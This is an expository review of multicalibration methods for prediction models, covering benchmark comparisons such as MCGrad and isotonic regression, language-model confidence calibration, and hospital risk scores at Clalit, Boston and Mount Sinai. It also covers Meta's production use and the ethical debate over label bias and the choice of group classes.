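Both kinds of correction were more useful on images and text. The 2018 algorithm lowered the worst group's error in five of six experiments. For a neural network that examines tissue images, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. For a model that detects toxic comments, the algorithm lowered it from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression lowered it to 0.032. For product reviews, the algorithm lowered it from 0.094 to 0.047, while isotonic regression lowered it to 0.078. Isotonic regression lowered the worst group's error in four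 of the six experiments, so Hansen and colleagues recommend trying it first.

Multicalibration algorithms also need data that could otherwise be used for training. For neural networks on the mortgage data, the worst group did best when the researchers held out 40% of the training data for correction, but overall accuracy was about two percentage points lower than with 10%, where it was highest. Using the same data for training and correction avoids this loss and worked about as well on the mortgage data for most models. On credit card data, it often made the worst group's error 0.05 to 0.1 higher than using held-out data. The best settings varied by dataset and model, and trying all the settings took one to two hours for a typical 100,000 held-out records, even for simple models.

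### Boosted trees that search for groups

In *MCGRAD*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the need to list groups and search for settings. Their method, developed mainly at Meta, takes a trained model and a set of attributes and fits gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each predict the errors left by the previous ones.

MCGrad adds the model's current score to the attributes that the trees can split on. A path through a tree might then select people who are under 30, rent, and have a score between 0.4 and 0.6, which is a group within a score bin. If these people repay more often than their scores imply, the tree raises their scores. Fitting the trees therefore includes the search for groups, so nobody has to specify them in advance.

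One round isn't enough, because the correction changes the scores. The trees found errors among people who had the same score before the correction, and there may be new errors among people who share a score after it. MCGrad therefore starts another round with the updated scores as input. It checks each round on held-out data and stops when the predictions get worse. If the first round makes them worse, it leaves the original model unchanged. On four of the largest datasets, MCGrad ran for 20 to 35 rounds. On six of the eleven datasets, the final error was more than twice as high when it stopped after one round.

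Another safeguard deals with scores close to 0 or 1. Among a few hundred people with a score of 0.001, probably nobody has the outcome, so the trees would tend to lower the score to zero. MCGrad allows a set of people to form its own cell only if p(1 − p), summed over their scores p, is at least 20. At a score of 0.001, that takes about 20,000 people.

Jin and colleagues' tree-based method runs only once and needs a list of groups. Such lists slow down predictions. With 1,000 groups, Tax and colleagues measured about 5,000 microseconds per prediction for the 2018 algorithm, 1,300 for Jin's method, and 20 for MCGrad.

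The experiments compared the methods on 11 datasets, each with 11,000 to 3.2 million people, always starting from logistic regression. One test used fewer than 15 named groups per dataset, the same ones Hansen and colleagues used. The other used a large collection of groups that a program generated by combining attributes.

| Average reduction in multicalibration error | Generated groups | Named groups |
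|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Jin and colleagues' method | 11.9% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
| 2018 algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |

The comparison on the named groups is fairer, because the 2018 algorithm and Jin's method received those groups as input and MCGrad did not. MCGrad was still slightly ahead on average, although it was best on only five of the 11 datasets. On the generated groups, much of its lead came from having more information. In the detailed results, a version of MCGrad whose inputs describe only the named groups reduced the error, averaged over the datasets, by about 58% on those groups but only about 14% on the generated ones, much like Jin's method. Searching a richer class therefore did little harm to the named groups and protected many others.

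### Why the two large studies seem to disagree

Hansen and colleagues found that correction rarely helps on tabular data, while Tax and colleagues report large gains and say their results contradict the earlier study. Differences in how each team measured error and how much data it had explain much of the conflict.

MCGrad's error measure shows how strong the evidence of miscalibration is. For each group, it finds the range of scores where predictions and outcomes differ most in total, then divides that difference by the standard deviation expected from chance. The dataset's error is the largest value in any group. Suppose everyone in a group has a score of 0.50 but 55% have the outcome. This gap is one standard deviation in a group of 100, which could easily be luck, but ten in a group of 10,000. The uncorrected model has an error of 4 on the medical survey and 87 on employment data with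 3.2 million people. Both errors are about 0.027 on an absolute scale, but only the second is clearly more than noise.

Worst-group ECE doesn't account for group size, so small groups with noisy rates tend to determine it. Weighting by size instead hides large errors in small groups, so Futami and Ishida report both measures. The choice of measure can also change which method seems to work. For decision trees on the medical survey, the 2023 methods reduced worst-group error from 0.261 to 0.156 when measured with ordinary bins, but only from 0.166 to 0.155 when measured with smoothing.

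Tax and colleagues also report smoothed worst-group ECE on the named groups, which allows a direct comparison with the earlier study.

| Dataset | People | Logistic regression | Isotonic regression | 2018 algorithm | MCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical survey | 11,079 | 0.082 | 0.071 | 0.105 | 0.076 |
| Credit card default | 30,000 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Mortgages | 114,185 | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
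| Travel time to work | 1,458,542 | 0.169 | 0.203 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Health insurance | 3,207,990 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.032 | 0.011 |
| Employment | 3,207,990 | 0.050 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.014 |

On the medical survey, the errors for logistic regression and the 2018 algorithm are almost the same as in the earlier study (0.083 and 0.104). On the two smallest datasets, no method reduces the error much. On the three largest, all from the US Census Bureau's yearly survey, both multicalibration methods reduce the error by more than half, and isotonic regression reduces it less on all three. Hansen and colleagues used no tabular dataset with more than about 200,000 people, so their finding holds for smaller datasets and doesn't carry over to millions of records.

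The starting model also matters. Logistic regression misses any pattern that depends on a combination of attributes. Boosted trees with access to all the attributes can supply those patterns, and MCGrad improved log loss, a standard measure of prediction error, by 10.4% on average. Such an improvement is unusual for a calibration method and suggests that MCGrad was also compensating for a weak model. The benchmark does not include boosted trees trained from scratch, so we can't tell how much of the gain a better model would have achieved alone. Hansen and colleagues tested stronger models, but not on datasets of this size.

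Neither study can show that a predictor is accurate for groups outside the collection it tested. Hansen and colleagues excluded groups below 0.5% of the data, and even the generated groups in the MCGrad study only combine recorded attributes. MCGrad's trees can also miss groups that they could represent. The training algorithm normally adds one split at a time and keeps it only if it reduces the error. It can therefore miss errors that follow the pattern of the classifier that accepts only Black men and white women, because splitting on race or sex alone doesn't reveal them. Groups in real data are rarely balanced so exactly, but errors that nearly cancel are still hard to find this way.

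### Confidence scores for language models

The same methods can correct a language model's estimate of whether its own answer is right. Most tests of these estimates report only an average over all questions. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and Yang (2026) asked models for their confidence on 200 multiple-choice questions, some unanswerable. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a squared error of 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.367. Random guesses with suitably low confidence would have an error of 0.1875. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

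*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) tests calibration within groups of answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Earlier work had corrected confidence scores by topic. The researchers added groups based on the reasoning the model writes before it answers, such as whether it considers several plausible answers or revises an earlier claim. A second language model sorted the answers into these groups.

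In the computer security example, grouping answers by topic alone hid large calibration errors. Among answers with a confidence between 70% and 80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% were right, so the scores seemed well calibrated. But when the model had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest, even though the average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

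On four sets of questions, adding the reasoning groups lowered the squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with correcting by topic alone. The calibration error of the worst topic stayed about the same, so the gain came from separating good answers from bad ones within topics. Fedorova and colleagues prove that adding groups can lower the squared error only if the new groups reveal errors that the existing ones miss. The reasoning groups revealed enough of these errors to improve calibration across topics even without topic information, compared with a correction that used no groups.

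## Hospital records and systems in use

Hospitals and health insurers use risk scores to decide who gets a bed, a drug or a phone call. Most studies of multicalibration in medicine are retrospective, meaning that researchers correct the scores in old records and compare them with what happened next, without affecting anyone's care. Clalit Health Services, Israel's largest health insurer and provider, and the technology company Meta have used corrected scores in practice.

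### Heart disease and fractures in Clalit's records

Doctors often start treatment once a patient's estimated risk passes a fixed threshold, so an error in the estimate can determine who gets treated. In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (2021), Barda, Yona and colleagues examined two established risk scores, the Pooled Cohort Equations for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for fractures caused by osteoporosis. They sorted patients into hundreds of groups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history, then applied an adapted version of the 2018 algorithm.

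Their main measure is the ratio between a group's average predicted risk and its actual rate of events, where 1 is perfect. The abstract of an earlier workshop talk, published by SlidesLive (2019), gives the spread of this ratio across the groups.

| | Cardiovascular disease | Fractures |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,021,041 | 1,116,324 |
| Ratio for all patients, before correction | 1.01 | 0.99 |
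| Middle 60% of groups, before correction | 0.81 to 1.49 | 0.87 to 1.25 |
| Middle 60% of groups, after correction | 0.97 to 1.07 | 0.95 to 1.03 |

Before correction, both scores were almost exactly right on average, but two-fifths of the groups had ratios outside the ranges in the third row. The correction removed most of this error without making the scores worse at ranking patients by risk. The journal version reports that the variance of the ratio across groups fell by 98.8% for cardiovascular disease and 94.3% for fractures. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, fell by about 89% and 76%.

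The method should work best under these conditions. Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, note that every group had at least 5,000 members, which avoids the noisy rates found in small groups. The researchers tested the corrected scores on patients whose records the algorithm had not used, but all of these patients came from Clalit. The ratio also checks only a group's average score, so it tests multiaccuracy, not multicalibration.

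In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) later tested whether such corrections last when the population changes, as theory predicts for shifts that the group class can express. They corrected models on one set of patients and tested them on another. In one experiment the new patients came from a different place and time, and the other simulated the effects of migration. On the new patients, the correction still reduced the average error in the groups' ratios by an average of 71.8% across the two experiments. This is good evidence that the corrections last, but only for these two shifts.

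### Emergency admissions at two Boston hospitals

An emergency department that can predict which patients will need a bed can start looking for one earlier. In the United States, Black patients wait longer than others for a bed after staff decide to admit them, so prediction errors could add to an existing disadvantage. Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, tested whether protecting race and gender separately is enough. They used records of 160,016 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2011 and 2019, and 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital in the summer of 2019.

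The researchers trained models to predict admission, then corrected the scores with a multicalibration algorithm. The group class contained each race or ethnicity and each gender in one version, and their combinations, such as Asian men, in another. They repeated the procedure 100 times, each time training on a different random half of the visits and testing on the rest. The table gives the expected calibration error, averaged over the combined groups.

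| Hospital | No correction | Attributes protected separately | Combinations protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Israel Deaconess | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Boston Children's | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |

Protecting combinations of attributes doubled the improvement at Beth Israel Deaconess, but at Boston Children's, most of the improvement came from protecting the attributes separately. The correction barely changed overall accuracy, with the AUC staying within 0.01 of the uncorrected model's at both hospitals.

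Lett and colleagues set the allowed error to 0.01, but the average error on the test data was still 0.065 at one hospital and 0.080 at the other. Some of this error is noise from groups with few visits. The smallest group at Beth Israel Deaconess, American Indian or Alaska Native men, made up 0.1% of the data, which is no more than about 240 visits in nine years. The error for this group fell from 0.119 with separate protection to 0.097 with combined protection, but the 95% intervals (0.060 to 0.163 and 0.033 to 0.159) largely overlap. The difference is statistically significant in the paper because the test compares results across the 100 trials. Those trials all divide up the same records, so they show that the gain doesn't depend on one lucky split, but not that it would recur with new patients.

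For Asian men, a larger group, the error fell from 0.091 to 0.062, and for Black women it fell from 0.102 to 0.089.

Lett and colleagues also used a different training method to reduce false negatives, which here are patients the model predicted would go home but the hospital admitted. At Beth Israel Deaconess, the average false-negative rate across the combined groups was 14.2% without correction, 13.2% when the method protected attributes separately and 12.5% when it protected combinations. Lett and colleagues take no position on whether the false-negative rate or calibration matters more for emergency care.

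The results support the argument against checking race and gender one at a time. They provide little evidence about rich group classes, because the groups at Beth Israel Deaconess were the ten combinations of five racial or ethnic categories and two genders. These groups were named in advance, so a hospital would not need to search for them, and they don't overlap, so it could correct each one separately.

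Because the outcome is admission, the scores also reflect staff decisions, which may differ from what patients needed. In the Beth Israel Deaconess data, 39% of visits by white patients ended in admission, compared with 14% of visits by Black patients. Differences in age or illness may explain some or all of this gap. But if staff had sent home Black patients who needed a bed, a model calibrated to past admissions would predict the same decisions for similar patients, and its calibration error would still be low.

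### Errors in scores that hospitals already use

Researchers can also use old records to audit a score already in use. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this without listing groups in advance. They trained a random forest to predict the outcome and counted how often its trees sorted two patients into the same cell. Patients whom the trees often sorted together formed a "pocket" of people who were similar in the ways that predict the outcome. The researchers then kept these pockets fixed and compared scores with outcomes on separate data, so that chance patterns in the first sample couldn't produce false alarms.

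One of the scores was APACHE IVa, which intensive care units use to compare their death rates with the rates expected from their patients' conditions. Earlier work had found that it predicts too many deaths. The audit found most of this error in a pocket of low-risk patients, which held half of the audited stays. Predicted mortality there was more than twice the actual rate, so a unit with many low-risk patients could appear to save more lives than it does. The audit also found a similar but less certain error in a pocket of mostly ventilated patients, and none in a pocket at moderate risk. Modenesi and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, partly because few hospitals contributed enough data to some pockets.

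The other example is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted costs, and its scores were roughly calibrated for costs in each racial group. But Black patients incurred lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the scores understated their needs. An audit that compared scores only with costs could not have revealed this problem, however rich the class of groups it checked.

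Modenesi and colleagues converted the scores into predictions of chronic illness and audited them on synthetic data based on the original study. They found no error overall, but the scores were too low in the sickest subgroup, which held a third of the data, and too high elsewhere. Black patients were overrepresented in the sickest subgroup. The error there affected everyone, but its size differed between Black and white patients. Correcting everyone in the subgroup by the same amount would fix the shared error and leave that difference in place.

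### A COVID-19 score fitted to published death rates

In early 2020, Clalit wanted to know which of its roughly 4.5 million members would be most likely to die if they caught COVID-19. It had no records of COVID-19 patients to learn from. The best available figures were death rates by age group and by sex in a report from the Chinese Center for Disease Control. These rates assign the same risk to all men, or to all 75-year-olds, whether they are healthy or have heart disease.

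Barda, Riesel and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model*, describe how Clalit combined these rates with its own records:

1. The team trained a model to predict who would go to hospital with a severe respiratory infection or sepsis, using data from before the pandemic. The model used 24 attributes, including age, earlier illnesses and blood test results.
2. They adjusted the Chinese death rates for differences in age and sex between the two populations.
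3. They compared the model's average score in each age group and each sex with the adjusted death rate, shifted the scores of any group that was off by more than one percentage point, and repeated this until every group was within the limit.

The third step takes several passes because the groups overlap. The largest corrections were for the oldest groups, whose original scores were far too low.

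This worked without patient records because the only outside data the correction algorithm needs is the outcome rate in each group. Barda and colleagues call the method multicalibration, but in the terms used here it is multiaccuracy, because it matches only group averages. Full multicalibration would have required death rates among people with the same score, which no published table could supply. The algorithm also left the differences between people of the same age and sex almost entirely to the original model, so it would not have helped if that model had ranked those people badly. The team had also planned to include groups with particular illnesses, but doubted the quality of the Chinese data on them.

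Clalit began using the scores in mid-March 2020, just before Israel's first death from COVID-19. Care providers phoned members with a risk of at least 10%, who made up 4.3% of those aged ten or over, to tell them about the danger and how to avoid infection. These members also received a text message, as did the 6.7% of members with a risk between 5% and 10%. Clalit also used the scores to help decide who got tested first. When a doctor judged that an infected patient didn't need to be hospitalized, the doctor reconsidered if the patient's risk was at least 10%, and the patient got more frequent follow-up if it was between 5% and 10%.

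The team could test the scores only after Clalit had started to act on them. By April 16, 4,179 members had tested positive, and 143 of them had died by mid-July. The table compares two cut-offs with the criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which classed people as high risk if they were 65 or older, lived in a nursing home or had one of several illnesses.

| Rule for high risk | Share of patients marked | Share of deaths among those marked | Death rate of those marked |
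|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 10% | 8% | 71% | 30% |
| Score of at least 5% | 15% | 88% | 20% |
| CDC criteria | 40% | 98% | 8% |

The CDC criteria flagged about 14 more of the 143 people who died than the 5% cut-off did, but they also flagged about 1,000 more people in total. The scores are more useful to an organization that can make only a limited number of phone calls. They also ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.943.

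The evidence on calibration is weaker. The corrected scores were much closer to actual death rates than the original scores, but the original model predicted a different outcome, so it was easy to improve on. The published calibration curves cover all patients together. Only five of the patients who died were under 60, too few to check calibration in each younger age group.

Using the scores may also have changed the outcomes used to test them. If the phone calls and closer follow-up saved lives, fewer people with high scores died, and accurate scores would seem too high. Barda and colleagues had no comparison group of similar members without these measures, and they do not report how many infections or deaths the scores prevented. In their view, the greatest weakness of their approach is that nobody can test such a model before using it, so Clalit's clinicians checked the predictions against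 their own knowledge.

### Production models at Meta

Meta uses multicalibration on a much larger scale. Its tree-based method, MCGrad, corrects hundreds of models and produces more than a million predictions per second. Tax and colleagues report results from two of Meta's systems for training models, and the evidence is stronger for one than for the other.

Meta ran live A/B tests on 27 models in its Looper system, sending some traffic to the old version of each model and some to a version with MCGrad. The old versions already used Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits an S-shaped curve to the scores and ignores group membership. In 24 of the 27 tests, the MCGrad version did significantly better on the measure chosen for that model, and Meta adopted it.

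Exact figures exist for only four of these models, whose area under the precision-recall curve (PRAUC) rose by 1.4%, 6.4%, 23.9% and 33.4%. PRAUC is high if the people with the highest scores mostly have the outcome. Platt scaling normally keeps people in the same order, so it can't change PRAUC. The larger gains therefore show that MCGrad added information the original models had missed, as it seemed to do in the benchmark experiments.

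On the other system, Tax and colleagues compared models with and without MCGrad on stored test data rather than in live tests. Log loss improved for 88.7% of 120 models, and expected calibration error (ECE) improved for 86%. In a later period, log loss improved for 80.3% of 65 models. The comparison models had no added correction, so a simpler method might have achieved part of the gain.

| Change with MCGrad | Log loss (lower is better) | PRAUC (higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) |
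|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 120 models | −1.4% | +0.3% | −54% |
| Worst tenth of 120 models, at least | +0.02% | −2.1% | +8% |
| Median of 65 models | −0.9% | +0.1% | −58% |
| Worst tenth of 65 models, at least | +1.8% | −4.9% | +26% |

For the typical model, calibration improved greatly and the other measures hardly changed. But in a tenth of the 65 models, the calibration error rose by 26% or more. MCGrad's check on held-out data is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if those data resemble the data the model will run on. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and traced most of the failures to mistakes by the engineers who had set up the data. In some cases, the training and test data clearly came from different populations, and in others, the engineers had given some records extra weight in training but not in testing. The same harm could occur without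 any mistake if the population changes after training.

The researchers also report that many engineers struggled to say which groups needed protection, few wanted to adjust settings, and they would not accept any loss of predictive performance. MCGrad was easier to adopt because it needs only a list of attributes and has default settings based on tests on 35 internal datasets. But this also means that engineers can apply it to a model without anyone having decided whom it should protect.

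The production figures all measure how well the models predict for all users combined. Tax and colleagues don't report production results for any separate group, or how Meta's treatment of disadvantaged people changed. With an average gain like this, a small group could have benefited greatly or not at all.

### Whether better scores change anyone's care

A more accurate score affects a patient only if somebody acts differently because of it. If a hospital reserves a bed when the chance of admission is at least 50%, correcting a score from 20% to 30% doesn't change the decision. Correcting many scores at once can change decisions in ways nobody intended.

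Mount Sinai, a group of hospitals in New York, uses a model called MUST-Plus to estimate each patient's risk of malnutrition every day and refers those at higher risk to a dietitian. Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, found that the scores were too high, especially for women. The average gap between predicted and actual risk was 24 percentage points for women and 15 for men. Logistic recalibration, an ordinary correction that shifts and stretches the scores, reduced the gap to one percentage point for women and two for men in a test on 17,278 later patients.

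But the share of malnourished patients the model identified fell from 75% to 35%, and to only 27% among women. Of the 4,005 malnourished patients in the test data, the model would have identified about 1,400 instead of 3,000, though fewer well-nourished patients would have seen a dietitian unnecessarily. The scores had become more accurate, but a cut-off that suits inflated scores is too high for accurate ones. Liou and colleagues expect a lower cut-off to find more malnourished patients. A hospital that corrected its scores by multicalibration and left its cut-off unchanged could have the same problem.

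A single cut-off may also suit some groups better than others. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (2025) examines a model that predicts prolonged opioid use. The cut-off at which the model became useful to doctors was much higher for high-risk patients. It was about 50% for those who had already taken opioids. Retraining improved the model's overall ranking of patients, but the differences between groups remained.

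*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 studies of ways to reduce bias, found in a search that ended in November 2022. Most reported success, but all were retrospective, and none evaluated its method in a working clinic. In a second review, Tseng and colleagues searched for studies up to October 2024 and graded 16 of them. They placed Clalit's study of heart disease and fractures in the middle grade, for methods tested on suitable clinical data. None reached the top grade, which required testing in clinical work. The more recent studies by Lett's and Kapash's teams also rely on past records.

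A hospital could measure the effect on patients by giving corrected scores to some of its wards, chosen at random, and the old scores to the rest. For each group of patients, it could then compare treatment, waiting times and deaths between the two sets of wards. Clalit acted on its scores but had no such comparison. Meta ran controlled tests and reported only the quality of predictions.

Even a well-designed trial might miss a real effect in the smallest groups. Suppose Beth Israel Deaconess had split nine years of visits by American Indian or Alaska Native men evenly between corrected and old scores, with about 80 visits for each. About 36% of visits by American Indian and Alaska Native patients ended in admission. At that rate, chance alone would typically produce a difference in admission rates of seven or eight percentage points, so the trial could detect only a very large effect.

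## Moral and legal argument: who chooses the class and what it leaves out

Someone has to choose the attributes, the outcome and the groups to check before anyone can test whether corrected scores help people. Most moral and legal objections to these methods concern those choices.

### People whose difference nobody recorded

A group class can use only what the data contain, and this limit may do the most harm to the people institutions know least about. A renter who has always paid in cash may have no payment history, so no function can separate her from someone who often missed payments. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept this limit. In their extreme case, the lender knows only whether each applicant belongs to the disadvantaged community. Predicting the community's average repayment rate for every member then satisfies multicalibration on any class, but the lender still refuses the members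 who would repay.

Sometimes the missing attribute is group membership. Auditors who don't know people's race often estimate it from surnames and census tracts. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2024) compares two ways of assigning a prediction error when membership is uncertain. One counts the error entirely against the person's most likely group. The other divides it among the groups in proportion to their probabilities. If a minority makes up 30% of every census tract and surnames don't help identify its members, it is never anyone's most likely group, so the first method assigns it no errors, while the second counts 30% of each person's error towards it.

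Dai and colleagues calibrate scores for every plausible clustering of people at once. Over T predictions, their total error grows like T^(1/2), compared with T^(2/3) for the natural approach of sorting people into clusters first and then calibrating within each cluster. For a million predictions, ignoring constants, their average error is 0.001, compared with 0.01 for clustering first.

However, their model assumes that people with the same record have the same chance of the outcome, whichever group they belong to. Let g be 1 for members of a group and 0 for others, and let w(x) be the probability that someone with data x is a member. Then

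E[g · (y − p(x))] = E[w(x) · (y − p(x))] + E[Cov(g, y | x)].

The left side is the group's true error, weighted by its size, and the first term on the right is the error that an auditor can estimate. The last term is the average covariance between membership and outcome among people with identical records. Suppose 1,000 applicants share a record and half belong to the group. Of the members, 40% repay, compared with 60% of the others. A score of 0.5 for everyone gives an estimated error of zero, but it is ten percentage points too high for members. The covariance is −0.05, which equals the size-weighted error the auditor misses. Proxies for group membership work if the record captures everything about the group that affects the outcome. Otherwise, the auditor misses this error even with perfect estimates of w.

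The best reply is that every method that predicts from the same data has this problem, and a rich class at least uses all the data. The face classifier that Kim and colleagues corrected improved most for dark-skinned women, although the auditor was given no information about skin colour. Where the data contain no trace of a group, the remedy is to collect more data. The renter could ask her landlord to report her payments, but she would then have to give up some privacy to get the accurate score that others already have.

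### Accurate predictions of an unjust outcome

A multicalibrated predictor reproduces whatever injustice the recorded outcomes contain. A well-known example is the commercial algorithm that selects patients for an extra-care programme by predicting their costs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile.

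| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost the next year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Costs for Black and white patients with the same score differed by 3% to 4%, but at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. This is because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poverty, mistrust and the way doctors treat Black patients. They conclude that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

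The researchers first estimated the effect with a simulation, replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm probably couldn't reach this figure, because the simulation used patients' actual conditions, which nobody knows in advance. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. In the top 3%, 14.1% of patients were Black when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The second model's top 3% accounted for less of the hospital's total costs (12.1% instead of 16.5%), which is a drawback if the aim is to save money. Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients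 with similar scores.

A richer class can make this problem worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the same case to study how the choice of attributes affects who gets selected when the recorded outcome is only a proxy for the real one. For example, suppose 20% of residents commit an offence in each of two equally large neighbourhoods, but the police arrest half of the offenders in one and a quarter in the other. A model that predicts arrest without using the neighbourhood gives everyone a score of 7.5%, so the two neighbourhoods get the same score, as their equal offence rates warrant. If the class includes the neighbourhoods, multicalibration requires scores of 10% and 5%, which predict arrests more accurately but offences less accurately.

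Hébert-Johnson and colleagues name "unfair" data as the most important problem that multicalibration does not address. They also accept a criticism by Kilbertus and co-authors that applies to any fairness condition using only scores, outcomes and attributes. For example, a community might earn less in one town because many members are still in training, and in another because employers discriminate. The two towns can still have identical loan records, so no test on those records can distinguish them.

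If the outcome is a bad measure of what matters, the best remedy is to replace it. The correction algorithm works with any outcome, so a hospital could calibrate its scores to chronic conditions instead of costs. The new outcome may also be flawed, because doctors can diagnose only the patients they see. Obermeyer's team therefore also compared blood tests and blood pressure and again found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

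A better measure doesn't help when the outcome is accurate but results from injustice. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a community that earns less because of past discrimination. Its members are less likely to repay loans, so even a lender who knew each applicant's exact probability of repaying would refuse more of them. They grant that preferential treatment may be right in such cases. They describe the equal error rates of Hardt and colleagues as a form of "corrective discrimination", and suggest applying such a correction to a predictor that is already multicalibrated.

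It helps to do it in that order, because if the lender keeps its scores accurate and lowers the cut-off for this community from 0.7 to 0.6, it knows that 30% to 40% of the additional borrowers will default. It can then set money aside, or arrange a guarantee so that those borrowers aren't left with debts they can't pay. If it raised the scores instead, it could no longer tell who was at risk. But the lender can't work out from accurate scores how large the correction should be, or who should pay for it.

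### Decisions from accurate scores

Scores can be accurate for every group even when the decisions based on them are less reliable for some groups than for others. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, study predictive parity. For a lender, this means that the people it accepts must be equally likely to repay in every group, and the same must hold among those it refuses. Even if the scores are the true probabilities, a single cut-off generally breaks this condition, because it puts people with different scores into the same category, and the mix of scores differs between groups.

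Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, half of whom will repay. In group A, 500 applicants have a score of 0.8 and 500 have 0.2. In group B, 500 have a score of 0.6 and 500 have 0.4. A lender with a cut-off of 0.5 accepts 500 people from each group.

| | Accepted applicants who repay | Refused applicants who would have repaid | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, single cut-off | 80% | 20% | 200 |
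| Group B, single cut-off | 60% | 40% | 400 |
| Group A, with predictive parity | 60% | 40% | 400 |
| Group B, with predictive parity | 60% | 40% | 400 |

Benger and Ligett show how to find the best rule that satisfies predictive parity, using only scores and group membership. In this example, the most accurate such rule changes only the decisions for group A. It accepts a random two-thirds of the applicants in A with a score of 0.8 and a random one-third of those with 0.2. The lender makes 200 more mistakes about A and no fewer about B. The rule also uses group membership, which can be illegal.

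This objection to accurate scores is weaker than it first seems, because predictive parity matters most to people who see the decision but not the score. If a college admits students from both groups by a single cut-off, an employer who knows only that two graduates were admitted has a reason to prefer the one from group A. A lender that still has the scores doesn't need acceptance to imply the same chance of repayment in both groups.

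The more promising way to help group B is to find out why its scores are so close together. If the lender never looked for differences within B, a richer class could separate good risks from bad and reduce the mistakes. But if the data contain no further information, the lender has to choose between predictive parity and accuracy, just as it has to choose between calibration and equal error rates, and no group class can settle either choice.

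### Does every detectable group have a claim?

A search might find that a lender's scores are too low for renters under 30 who changed their phone number last year. Many philosophers would deny that these people suffer discrimination. In *Born Free and Equal?* (2013), Lippert-Rasmussen limits discrimination to socially salient groups. A group is socially salient if being seen as a member affects how people treat each other in many areas of life. Hellman's *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) compares a school principal who seats students by the first letter of their surname with one who seats them by race. Both use a trait irrelevant to seating, but only the second demeans anyone, because of the history of racial segregation.

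Scholars of intersectionality have a related objection. Crenshaw's argument about the General Motors case concerned how racism and sexism combine in Black women's lives, not just two attributes in a file. In a 2022 paper on whether "intersectionally fair" algorithms are fair to women of colour, Kong argues that equalizing statistics across combinations of attributes misses this because it deals with attributes instead of oppression. Kong also sees a dilemma, since designers must either keep dividing groups by class, disability and so on without end, or stop somewhere and leave some groups unprotected. Dai and colleagues cite similar critics, who doubt that equal performance across rigid demographic categories amounts to fairness. Dai and colleagues would rather derive groups from the population's data. They don't claim that this resolves the problem, and clusters in the data can't reveal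 a group's history either.

Because the search for large errors ignores history, it helped white men far more than Black women in the income experiment by Kim and colleagues.

The opposing view is that anyone is entitled to accurate treatment if the information for it is available. Lippert-Rasmussen himself wrote in 2011 that treating people as individuals means taking account of all relevant information that is reasonably available. The founding paper's standard, that somebody could have identified the group efficiently from the data, is close to a computational version of this. The lender's 200 good risks therefore have a fair complaint even if they share only savings and a steady job.

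These two positions are compatible. The 200 can complain that the lender was careless with their files, while Black women who receive wrong scores can complain of both carelessness and discrimination. The second complaint is often more serious because the same group tends to face the same error elsewhere. If each of five lenders refuses a good applicant 30% of the time, all five will refuse the same person only 0.24% of the time when their errors are independent, but up to 30% of the time when they share the same prejudice.

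Shared software can do the same to a group with no history of mistreatment. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one firm may not wrong anyone, but that an algorithm used by many firms can shut people out of a whole field. Young renters with new phone numbers would have a much stronger claim if every bank bought its scores from one company.

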